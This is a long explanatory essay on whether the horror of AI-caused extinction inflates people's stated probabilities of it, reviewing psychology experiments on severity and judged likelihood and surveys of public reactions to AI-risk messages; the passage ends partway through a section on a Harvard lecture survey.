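# Does the severity of AI catastrophe raise the probabilities people give for it? The evidence

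## What the question is and what would answer it

P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or do it comparable harm. AI researchers have traded such estimates for years, but they reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported his figure alongside the 10% to 20% given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%. The most extreme views are much further apart. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot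 less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to worry about the species vanishing within five years. Members of the public disagree about as widely as specialists do. In nearly every group in a large 2022 forecasting exercise, answers ran from 0% to about 75%, according to Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

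Some readers suspect that high estimates come more from the horror of the outcome than from evidence for it. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, come closer to this suspicion when they write that such estimates mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI". Critics tend to conflate the claims that the estimates are baseless, that they are inflated, and that dread inflates them. But a baseless number can be too low as easily as too high, and an inflated one may have a cause other than dread. Narayanan and Kapoor do argue that the estimates lean upward, but they mostly blame the kind of person who goes into AI research or forecasting, the habits of a close community and the rules for scoring forecasts. All of those could raise an estimate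 even if nobody found the outcome frightening, so the claim about severity needs its own evidence.

### Terms

A *stated credence* is the probability a person reports when someone asks for one. Tversky and Kahneman observed in *Judgment under uncertainty* that people mostly express beliefs about uncertain events in phrases such as "I think that" or "chances are", and only occasionally in numbers, so a stated credence turns something vaguer into a number. It may also differ from what the person believes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists small talk, attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that among people who work on AI safety, giving a high number has become a way to signal commitment to the cause.

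A *severity effect* is a rise in judged or reported probability that the badness of the outcome causes while the evidence stays the same. The rise can happen when people judge the probability or when they report it. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argued that judgments of how likely an outcome is and how good or bad it would be depend on each other, although much advice on risky decisions assumes that people can make them separately, likelihood first. Weber explained the dependence by *asymmetric loss*, which means that guessing too low may do more harm than guessing too high, or the reverse. Suppose someone thinks the right figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the harm from a mistake grows in proportion to its size. If guessing too low and guessing too high are equally harmful, the best single answer is 5%. If guessing too low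 is four times as harmful as guessing too high by the same amount, the best answer is 8%, even though the person's beliefs are the same.

The severity of a catastrophe could also lower the probability people give for it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he long resisted thinking about the subject, partly because a high estimate would have given him moral responsibilities he preferred to avoid. A fair test has to allow for an effect in either direction.

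*Framing* means changing how a question or message is presented without changing the facts. Writing "3 in 100" instead of "3%" is framing, and so is reminding people that extinction would include their own children. Raising the death toll in a question is not framing, because the question then describes a different event.

Researchers usually summarize many answers with the *median*, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the *mean*, the sum divided by the number of people. If five people say 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 90%, the median is 3% and the mean is about 21%. If the highest answer drops from 90% to 40%, the mean falls to about 11% and the median stays at 3%. A severity effect confined to a few frightened people would therefore change the mean but might not change the median.

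*Catastrophe* here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* means the human population falling below 5,000. Both definitions come from a 2022 forecasting tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, and Hadshar and the institute describe its questions together. The participants were *domain experts*, chosen by the institute for their knowledge of a particular risk such as AI or nuclear weapons, and *superforecasters*, who had top records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. The median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the domain experts specialists and the superforecasters generalists.

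### Why severity is hard to isolate

It is hard to test whether the severity of extinction raises the probability people give it by comparing it with a milder catastrophe, such as AI killing more than 10% of humanity, because the two are different events. The milder one also includes extinction, so anyone who gives 3% to extinction by AI must give at least 3% to the catastrophe. Giving the catastrophe only 2% would be a logical mistake, however likely either event really is.

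Even a slow decline to 5,000 people by 2100 would have to include a five-year period in which humanity lost at least a tenth of its members. If at least 90% of people survived every five-year period, then at least about 19% (0.9 to the sixteenth power) would remain after sixteen periods, or eighty years. That is roughly 1.5 billion out of 8 billion, even with no births.

The relation between the two events takes the form of a product:

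P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe)

The last factor is the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. It cannot exceed 1, so people with coherent probabilities never rate extinction as more likely than catastrophe, however much it frightens them. A lower figure for extinction is therefore no evidence against a severity effect. If the evidence supports a 4% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-forty chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Someone who reports 4% and 1% gives extinction the lower number but still overstates it tenfold. Others can't detect that error without knowing the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, which nobody knows for AI.

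Much of the public debate is less structured than this, because people use the word "doom" for events that do not fit inside one another. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a widely cited question to AI researchers, which covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI took over and everyone lived, that would count as a yes to the researchers' question but not as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. Someone can therefore give 20% to the researchers' question and 5% to catastrophe without contradiction.

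Estimates with different deadlines are also hard to compare. Extinction by 2030 would also count as extinction by 2036, so the same percentage is a stronger claim with the earlier date. Shendruk's article changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030", which makes his claim more extreme. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing such figures because their definitions, time horizons and conditions all vary.

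### Worry, answer scales and precaution

A high number can also come from things that people easily mistake for a severity effect. For example, someone asked how likely AI is to kill everyone may answer a different question and report how much the idea troubles them. The figure then measures worry, which does not have to rise and fall with probability. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026), the investment writer Joe Wiggins asks readers to imagine a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing all human life at some point in the next 50 years. He expects most of them to hold off on using it, and observes that comparable claims about AI have provoked nothing like that reaction. If he is right, plenty of people can hear or repeat a high probability without much dread, which makes dread a less obvious source of the number.

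The same probability can also express different attitudes. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, though almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. A person who says 10% to mean "I have no idea" is not estimating a probability, so their answer is not evidence that severity raises estimates.

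The answer scale alone can inflate the probabilities people give. If people must answer in whole percentages, someone who believes the risk is one in a million has to choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is ten thousand times too high. If a hundred people share that belief and ten of them answer 1% while the rest answer 0%, the mean is 0.1%, a thousand times what any of them believes. The same would happen with an equally rare but harmless event, so a researcher can compare the two to separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the stakes.

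The confusion that matters most for policy is mistaking precaution for a high probability estimate. The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm, so a small probability can justify a large effort. Explaining why he agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety, Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. He joined without sharing its founder's level of concern, because the stakes are high and he does not know how worried he ought to be. Someone who reasons this way may sound as if they have a high p(doom) even if theirs is very low. As Weber put it, the weight an outcome carries in a choice does not simply reflect how probable the chooser thinks it is.

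That sum already includes the badness of extinction in the size of the harm. A severity effect would count it again in the probability. If dread led people who believed the probability was 0.1% to say 1%, the expected loss would rise tenfold without any new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the sum for a different reason, which would apply even if nobody's probability were inflated. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should settle what a person believes, and they think that multiplying a guess by an enormous harm is a poor basis for drastic policy.

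### Four tests

The most direct test is to change the severity and nothing else, and see whether the stated probability rises. For example, a researcher could ask how likely a valve in a chemical plant is to fail, giving everyone the same failure record but placing the plant in a desert for some people and beside a school for others. The valve is equally likely to fail in both places, so a higher answer for the plant by the school is a severity effect. This works because the harm comes after the event that people judge. Extinction can't be tested this way, because the deaths are the event. A researcher could instead ask about an AI system escaping its developer's control, and vary whether it runs a warehouse or a power grid. But people may assume that engineers guard a power grid better, or that only a more capable system would run one, and then the versions differ in more than severity.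 Researchers can still vary the framing, by describing the same extinction coldly to some people and vividly to others. Higher answers from the second group would show that dwelling on the horror raises the probabilities people give, but not how much horror already contributes to their answers without the vivid description.

Another approach uses the product above to compare shares. A person who gives 8% to catastrophe and 4% to extinction thinks half of all AI catastrophes would leave almost nobody alive. The true share is unknown, so the best available way to judge whether theirs is too large is to compare it with the share they give for nuclear war or a pandemic, and to consider their reasons for treating AI differently. Those reasons may be good, since an AI system that wanted to remove all humans could hunt for survivors, which a virus cannot do. Researchers can also extend the comparison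 to smaller harms. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters give probabilities for a series of losses, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to 10% of the world's population. Events near the bottom of that range do happen, so they offer some check on the probabilities near the top.

Comparing AI with other risks can hold the death toll fixed, for example by asking about an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war that each kill more than 10% of humanity. If the toll alone raises estimates, it should raise them for both, and people who disagree about AI because some feel the stakes more keenly should disagree in the same way about nuclear war. High estimates or deep disagreement for AI alone would point to something specific to AI. However, nuclear weapons have a history that constrains reasonable estimates, while AI catastrophe has none, and dread may affect estimates more where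 evidence is thin. People may also find an equal death toll worse if a machine causes it.

The remaining test holds the harm fixed and changes the evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters estimated the probability of the same catastrophe, more than 10% of people dead within five years, in a world of slow AI progress and in a world of rapid progress. If dread alone determined their answers, they would give the same probability for both worlds. Forecasters who give different probabilities must be relying partly on beliefs about how AI causes harm, but both of their answers could still be too high. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 0.5% in the slow world and 1.5% in the rapid one, and the forecaster reports 2% and 6%. The reported risk correctly triples between the worlds, but it is four times too high in each.

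## Laboratory experiments on severity and judged probability

Psychologists mostly test for a severity effect with invented stories and pictures, because a high estimate for a terrible real event may come from its rarity or publicity rather than its severity. Terrible events tend to happen less often than mildly bad ones, and the news covers fires and accidents more heavily than their frequency warrants. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same picture and changing only what it represented.

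### Poisonous apples and sour apples

The picture was a grid of 2,236 coloured cells representing the trees in an orchard. Grey trees bore delicious fruit. Some participants read that a pesticide had made the yellow trees' fruit fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there despite his warnings. Others read that the yellow trees' fruit was merely sour. Everyone saw three maps, on which yellow trees made up less than 5%, half and more than 90% of the orchard, and estimated the chance that the daughter would pick from a yellow tree if she chose at random. Each map stayed in view and showed the correct proportion, which was the same for both groups, but it had too many cells to count in the two or three minutes that people usually spent, so they had to judge by eye.

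The researchers ran the experiment three times, and each time people gave higher estimates for the poisonous apples. For the third run, they changed the colours, matched the wording of the two stories more closely, and used maps in which about 20%, 50% or 80% of the trees were bad.

| Run | People analysed | Average rise with poisonous apples | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73 | about 5 points | 9% |
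| Second | 100 | about 2.5 points | 4% |
| Third | 227 | about 3 points | 2% |

The rises, in percentage points, follow from the test statistics that Harris (2009) reports for the same experiments in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*. The last column shows partial eta squared, which here is the share of the variation between people's average estimates that the choice of story accounts for.

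These effects are small. Participants answered on a scale with five-point steps, so a rise of 2.5 points is equivalent to half of the answers going up by one step. The second and third results were barely statistically significant. If severity made no difference, differences that large would still occur by chance a little more than 4% of the time. The share of variation explained shrank as the samples grew, which is common when an early result is partly due to luck.

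Ordinary misjudgment caused more error than severity did. On the map where less than 5% of the trees were bad, people who read about sour apples answered 13% on average. Nobody can guess below zero, so when the true chance is small, most large errors are overestimates, whether or not the outcome is frightening.

### The cost of guessing too low

Harris and colleagues explain their results by asymmetric loss, as Weber had explained earlier findings. In his thesis, Harris gives the example of someone whose colleague has gone to hospital with meningitis. If they underestimate their own chance of catching it, they may ignore the first symptoms until it is too late, whereas overestimating it loses them some sleep and an hour at the doctor's. Neither mistake matters much with a cold, so there is less reason to lean towards a high estimate.

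How far someone should shift their reported figure depends on how uncertain they are and on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The person in the earlier example thinks all values from 0% to 10% are equally likely, and the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. Raising their figure slightly helps if the truth is higher and hurts if it is lower. If overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, raising the figure helps on average only until the truth is as likely to be below it as above it, so the best figure to report is 5%.

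Now suppose that the penalty for guessing too low is nine times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount. Raising the figure then reduces the average penalty until the truth is nine times as likely to be below the figure as above it. This happens at 9%, where nine-tenths of the range is below the figure. If the penalty is one unit for each point too high, the average penalty is 12.5 units for a report of 5%, 4.5 for 9%, and 5 for 10%.

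The general rule is:

probability that the truth is below the best report = cost of guessing too low ÷ (cost of guessing too low + cost of guessing too high)

Statisticians call such a value a quantile, and the rule is standard in forecasting. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the rule for any outcome that a forecaster must summarize in one number. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), which is about call centres, credits it to Koenker and Bassett's 1978 work and a later paper by Gneiting.

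However much worse it is to underestimate a probability than to overestimate it, the best report stays within the range the person already finds plausible. If that range is 0% to 10% and underestimating is 99 times as bad, the best report is 9.9%, and no ratio can raise it above 10%. Severity can therefore raise reports most when people are most uncertain. If underestimating is nine times as bad, someone whose range is 0% to 0.2% should report 0.18% instead of 0.1%, while someone whose range is 0% to 50% should report 45% instead of 25%.

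The report never quite doubles in these examples, but only because all values in the range are equally likely. Someone might instead think there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. If underestimating and overestimating are equally bad, their best report is 0.1%. If underestimating is nine times as bad, it is 20%, which is 200 times as high. People who think AI is very probably harmless, but suspect that those raising the alarm may have good reason to, hold beliefs roughly like these, so even a modest asymmetry could greatly change the probability they report.

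### When nobody can act on the estimate

After two experiments in which severity had no detectable effect, Harris made the point that a wrong estimate can do harm only if somebody acts on it. Participants read about a British bomber that was running out of fuel and had to drop its bomb on a landscape with a river running through it. The bomb would not explode if it fell in the river. Some participants read that the land on either side was a crowded city and that an explosion would kill all its inhabitants, while others read that it was empty fields. They then judged from a picture how likely the bomb was to hit land. The two groups gave similar answers in both the first experiment, with 61 people, and the second, with 110, which added a grid to make the picture more like the orchard. The journal article left out both experiments, so its results look more consistent than those in the thesis.

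Harris suggests that severity made no difference because the pilot had no choices left, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. To test this, he gave 192 people the story of the poisonous apples with different endings. Some read that the farmer could do nothing more to protect the girl. Others read that the farmer was considering an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him decide. Estimates averaged about three points higher in the version with the fence, about the same as the rise from sour to poisonous apples. Fear can't easily explain this, because the girl faced the same death in both versions and people usually feel more afraid when they have less control.

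A further experiment, with 205 people, varied severity and control together. In its scenario, the Royal Air Force needed a training site, and debris from crashes might fall on a town or on wasteland. Participants gave higher estimates for the town than for the wasteland when the air force was still choosing a site and asked for advice, but not when only one site was available. The direct test of whether severity mattered more when there was a choice was not significant, but the four averages did fit the predicted pattern in a separate test.

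The evidence that control matters is therefore suggestive at best. It rests partly on finding no effect in the bomber story, and samples of that size could easily miss a rise of three points. The stories also differed in more than control. People who gave the farmer an estimate for his decision were advising him, which gave them reasons to be careful that an onlooker would not have.

### Dice, poisoned water and real money

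Later experiments make control look less important. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) tested severity alongside the much better-known idea that people expect bad things to happen to others and not to themselves. In their third study, 389 people in the United States each judged two stories online. In one, a container was about to fall from the air above a network of underground watercourses. It held either a poison that would kill thousands of people if it got into the water or a harmless material that would slightly change the taste. In the other, participants judged the chance of getting at least two sixes in four throws of a die, with either $100 or nothing at stake. Half of the participants read stories about themselves or their own city, and the rest read stories about someone else or a city in Europe.

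People gave higher estimates when the outcome was worse, and the data favoured a model with a severity effect over one without it by a factor of 13. Severity explained about 2.5% of the variation, close to the figure for the third orchard experiment. People rated the danger to themselves no lower than the danger to others, so there was no sign of optimism. The true probability for the dice was 13% and the average estimate was 23%, so again most of the error had nothing to do with severity.

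Harris and colleagues then used real money. They asked 200 people on a London campus about a game played with a bag of six counters, one of them red. The player draws a counter four times, putting it back each time. Participants who were told that the player would lose £5 if the red counter came out at least once put the chance of that at 45.7% on average. Those told nothing about a loss put it at 37.2%. This gap of 8.5 points is the largest in any of these experiments, but it does not show which group was wrong. The true chance is about 52%, so those told about the loss were closer.

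When the researchers repeated the game with better safeguards and analysed 189 people, the loss no longer made an overall difference to people's estimates, though people did give higher estimates for a loss of their own than for someone else's. A combined analysis found no reliable difference between the two runs, so the researchers attributed the discrepancy to chance.

These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation from control. Someone could still call off the container drop, but people playing with dice or counters can't use an estimate to avoid losing. If severity raises estimates in those games too, then either people lean towards caution out of habit, even where it can't help them, or asymmetric loss is not the whole explanation.

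### Weather forecasters

Severity also affects how professional forecasters classify likelihood. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, worked with weather services in Southeast Asia on warnings that use a grid from the World Meteorological Organization. The rows run from very low to high likelihood, and the columns from minimal to severe impact. The researchers told forecasters the numerical chance of a particular impact and asked which cell they would tick. The columns already showed severity, so forecasters didn't need to exaggerate the likelihood to convey it. Even so, the 213 forecasters in the main study tended to choose a higher likelihood row for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same numerical chance.

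Severity explained 17% of the variation. This is far more than in the orchard study, but the two figures are not comparable because each forecaster here judged both severe and minor impacts, which removes many of the differences between people from the calculation. The results were also inconsistent across countries. The effect appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, while a pilot study with 150 forecasters had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. The researchers suggest that Malaysian and Filipino forecasters may have responded less because the survey was not in their first language. That does not obviously explain the pilot results, and some of the national samples were small, with only 23 people in Malaysia.

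The same forecasters also translated warnings back into percentages. They gave higher percentages to severe impacts than to minor ones in the same likelihood row, although the size of the difference varied by country. They did not allow for the possibility that the issuer had already rounded the likelihood up. Severity can therefore raise a probability twice, first when a forecaster turns a number into a word and again when a reader turns the word back into a number.

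Few of the forecasters thought they worked this way. When asked whether they would raise the likelihood row for a severe impact or keep it the same, between 17% and 32% in each country chose to raise it. Their answers were unrelated to the warnings they had issued. Liefgreen and colleagues also point out that asymmetric loss can lower a forecast. A red warning is expensive and disruptive, so a forecaster who is about to issue one may have reason to understate the likelihood.

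These experiments don't settle whether severity changes what people believe or only what they report. The researchers gave the forecasters the percentages, so severity probably changed only the label they chose, not their belief. For the orchard experiment, Harris leans towards a change in belief. The participants who wrote to him afterwards only wanted to know how accurate they had been, which suggests that they weren't deliberately inflating their answers. He also cites a 1999 experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the other side's limit. Their estimates leaned in their own favour, and some people still believed them after the other side had disclosed its real limit. But a few messages are weak evidence, and the truck experiment was about bargaining, where people leaned towards what they hoped for. The orchard results would look the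 same if people privately thought 10% and told the farmer 15% to be on the safe side.

### Results that point the other way

Fear can also make people see less danger. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people identified a pattern on a screen as one of two types. One type meant that a mild electric shock or, in most of the experiments, a loss of money might follow within seconds. Correct answers could earn participants a bonus, but their answers did not affect whether the shock or loss followed. Participants were still worse at recognising the patterns that signalled a possible shock or loss, especially when the patterns were hard to make out. They reported more anxiety when the possible losses were larger, but the size of the loss did not significantly change the bias. The bias disappeared when the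 researchers presented the money as a possible gain instead.

Lack of control could explain why this differs from the orchard result. Nobody could prevent the shock, so recognising the threat wouldn't have protected them, while disbelief brought some comfort. But the players in the £5 game couldn't prevent their loss either, and the first time they leaned towards pessimism. The type of task may matter more than control, because deciding what one saw in a blurred pattern is different from choosing a number to estimate a chance. Before these results appeared, Harris (2017) proposed in *What Can Attention Teach Us about Optimism?* that good and bad outcomes both attract attention and can therefore both seem likelier than neutral ones. That would explain both the severity effect and some wishful thinking about good outcomes, but not why people would miss a threat in front of them.

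Some apparent evidence of a severity effect in people's work can be explained more simply by the rarity of the events. Researchers have found that radiographers overestimate the chance that a growth is malignant, and that weather forecasters overestimate the chance of severe weather. Harris points out that malignant tumours are relatively rare, and that people overestimate the chance of rare events in general. To find a severity effect, researchers have to control for the *base rate*, which is how common an event is.

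Studies that control for base rates have had mixed results. Fischer and Jungermann (1996) told people that drugs for a certain disease cause headaches in 10 out of 1,000 cases, and asked what numbers the word "rarely" covered in a leaflet about one such drug. The severity of the side effect made no difference. Harris objects that the figure of 10 in 1,000 gave everyone the same starting point. That is a fair complaint, though any attempt to hold the base rate fixed runs some risk of doing this. Weber and Hilton (1990) controlled for base rates in three studies and found higher estimates for more severe events only with some of their materials. Harris notes that these included a decision about a flu vaccine, which fits his account of control. But there were just four such scenarios, and they differed in much besides control.

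Base rates may also explain the forecasters' warnings. A 40% chance is high for an event that normally has a 20% chance. Severe impacts are rarer than minor ones, so forecasters may have chosen a higher row because 40% really is unusually high for a severe impact. Liefgreen and colleagues accept this possibility but cite other work that counts against it. In one experiment, people read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They took this to mean a higher probability when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island. Only the consequences of the rise differed, so its rarity can't explain the result.

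### From orchards to AI

The laboratory results give reason to suspect that severity affects p(doom), but they don't show by how much. The smallest true chance in the orchard experiments was a little under 5%, whereas the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%. Nobody knows whether severity adds a few points to an estimate or multiplies it. If it adds three points, someone who believes the chance is 0.4% will report 3.4%, more than eight times as high. If it raises estimates by about a quarter, roughly the effect of adding three points to the orchard's 13%, the same person will report 0.5%. In the first two orchard experiments, the rise was about the same size on all three maps, which slightly favours addition. But the scale had five-point steps, so finer differences would have been hard to detect.

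The results also don't show the effect of severity growing with the number of deaths. Severity explained similar shares of the variation for the apples, which threatened one child, and the container, which threatened thousands of people. It had no detectable effect for the bomb, which would have killed a whole city. None of these outcomes comes near extinction.

Uncertainty about AI also differs from uncertainty in the orchard experiment, where people were unsure only of what they could see and a patient participant could have counted the trees. The probability of an AI catastrophe can't be found by counting, and reasonable people could give a much wider range of estimates. If asymmetric loss is the right explanation, severity could raise estimates of AI risk by more than it could in any of these experiments. But wishful thinking also grew as the evidence became harder to interpret, so the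 same uncertainty could increase denial.

Asymmetric loss would affect people differently. A researcher who hopes a warning will lead to better safeguards has a reason to raise their estimate, while an executive who expects a high figure to bring costly regulation has a reason to lower theirs, much like the forecaster about to issue a red warning. Someone who thinks nothing can be done has no reason to adjust their estimate in either direction. Asymmetric loss also can't produce an estimate by itself. It could lead to Yampolskiy's 99.99% only if he already thought that figure plausible, and most of the explanation would then be why he thought so.

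The experiments also leave out how people gather evidence, which matters a great deal for AI. Harris and his co-authors gave participants all the relevant evidence at once, so severity could only affect how they interpreted it. Anyone forming a view about AI has to decide what to read, whom to trust and when to stop looking. A frightened person may search longer for ways that things could go wrong, or may avoid the subject, as Gowers did for a long time. Either way, fear would change the estimate by changing the evidence behind it. That is not a severity effect as defined here, and experiments like the orchard one cannot detect it.

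## Experiments that change the message or the answer scale

Harris and his colleagues held the evidence fixed and changed the stakes. Researchers who study reactions to AI risk usually show people headlines, videos or talks about AI catastrophe instead, which emphasize how bad it would be and often give reasons to think it could happen. If people's estimates then rise, the cause could be fear or persuasion. Some of these researchers also ask about worry or willingness to act instead of probability, so we may learn little about people's p(doom) from a strong reaction to a message.

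### Headlines about human extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked whether talk of extinction draws public attention away from problems such as biased software and job losses. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in the United Kingdom. A control group read no headlines. The other participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, which presented AI as a threat to human existence, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

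In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they thought it was that "AI will cause or be capable of causing the described issue". The existential headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. But the question mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Someone who learns that AI could wipe out humanity might give a higher rating while still believing that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem, and in the later experiments they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

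The likelihood rating is the study's closest measure to a stated credence, although a 4 out of 10 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage. The main article reports regression results for the effect of existential headlines on this rating for immediate harms, where the effect was inconsistent, but not for existential risks. The study's clearest finding is therefore about what people think AI is capable of.

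Even that finding depended on the scale. In the third experiment, the capability rating for existential risks rose by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 6% of the range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31, about 3% of the range, and the result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

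Participants thought existential risks less likely than immediate harms. That doesn't count against a severity effect, because existential risks may be much less likely than participants thought. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to show the difference, or many people may not have been picturing the end of humanity when they answered. If they weren't, severity would have done little to raise their estimates.

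In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The rise was smaller in the third experiment and not statistically significant after the correction. A darker mood could raise these ratings, but so could the impression that AI is powerful, since a machine that can escape human control can presumably also spread misinformation. Comparing headlines about extinction with no headlines also doesn't isolate the effect of severity, because a newspaper report that scientists fear extinction gives readers who had never heard of those fears a good reason to take the idea more seriously.

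### What people find compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make the public likely to press for regulation of AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical participant saw each message about three times. The study had no control group because the researchers were comparing the messages with each other.

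Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest. Existential risk came last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

This method only ranks messages, so one that comes last may still persuade people. Participants also didn't give probabilities. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone may see no point in a petition, and someone who puts the chance at one in a million may still find the message gripping.

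Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is more relevant to severity than the ranking itself. They draw on terror management theory, a psychological theory of how people defend themselves against reminders of death. On this theory, a message about extinction makes people anxious, so they play it down, avoid it or reject it. If they also lower their estimates of how likely extinction is, then severity reduces the probabilities the public gives. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people in the AI safety community seem unusual in being able to engage with such messages, so they might affect specialists differently.

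Their survey did not test any of this, and they list other reasons why the theme might do badly. People have no experience of an AI takeover to draw on, and most people underestimate how fast exponential growth can be. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, but they did better than those about existential risk, so a reminder of death is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

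A 2024 poll gives another reason not to treat "compelling" as meaning "likely". In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, around 570 Americans over four rounds estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their probability again. One argument was a dummy, introduced as a reason AI might threaten humanity but saying only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third of the eleven for how compelling people found it, but third from last for how much it raised their probabilities. A reader of the study pointed out that people may have thought it a good argument about music.

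### Probabilities before and after a message

In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, with 500 people, the arguments other than the dummy raised estimates by only about 1.3 points on average. Overall, 20% of people raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

An earlier, much smaller round had produced the opposite result. In that round, each argument had counterarguments listed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Extinction is equally bad whether or not counterarguments are listed, so severity can't explain the reversal. People in the earlier round seem to have responded to the reasons given, or at least to seeing that there were reasons on the other side.

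The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing dangerous tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a second species or a hostile agent did less to raise them. If dread drives the estimates, one might expect the reverse. But only about 45 of the 500 participants read each of the eleven arguments, and some answers made little sense. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts itself calls the poll small and scrappy.

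The dummy argument, which was about music, was still useful because it showed how much answers change when people have read nothing relevant. At least two of the real arguments did worse than it at raising estimates. Studies without such a comparison call for more caution, even when they report larger changes.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one of them, a study by Alexia Georgiadis. The Observatory wants to make the public more aware of existential risks. Georgiadis recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten surveys of 50, and had them read an article or watch a video about the dangers of AI. Before and after, they gave the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise in the AI Impacts poll.

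Videos raised estimates more than articles did, but their content also differed, so vividness may not be the reason. A reader of the summary thought that a CNN clip with the physicist Stephen Hawking had done especially well, and suggested that his reputation might explain it. A warning from a respected scientist can be dramatic, but it is also evidence about the risk. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to see, since they answered the same question before and after a message arguing for one answer.

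### An evening at Harvard

The most detailed study of this kind, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, comes from a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. It is by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was also the speaker, and he presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with Kestin for about 35 and then took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, asking, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing.

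About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. There was no control group. The survey used the widely cited question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The answers are conditional on that assumption, so someone who expects governments to step in could give 60% here and a much lower overall estimate.

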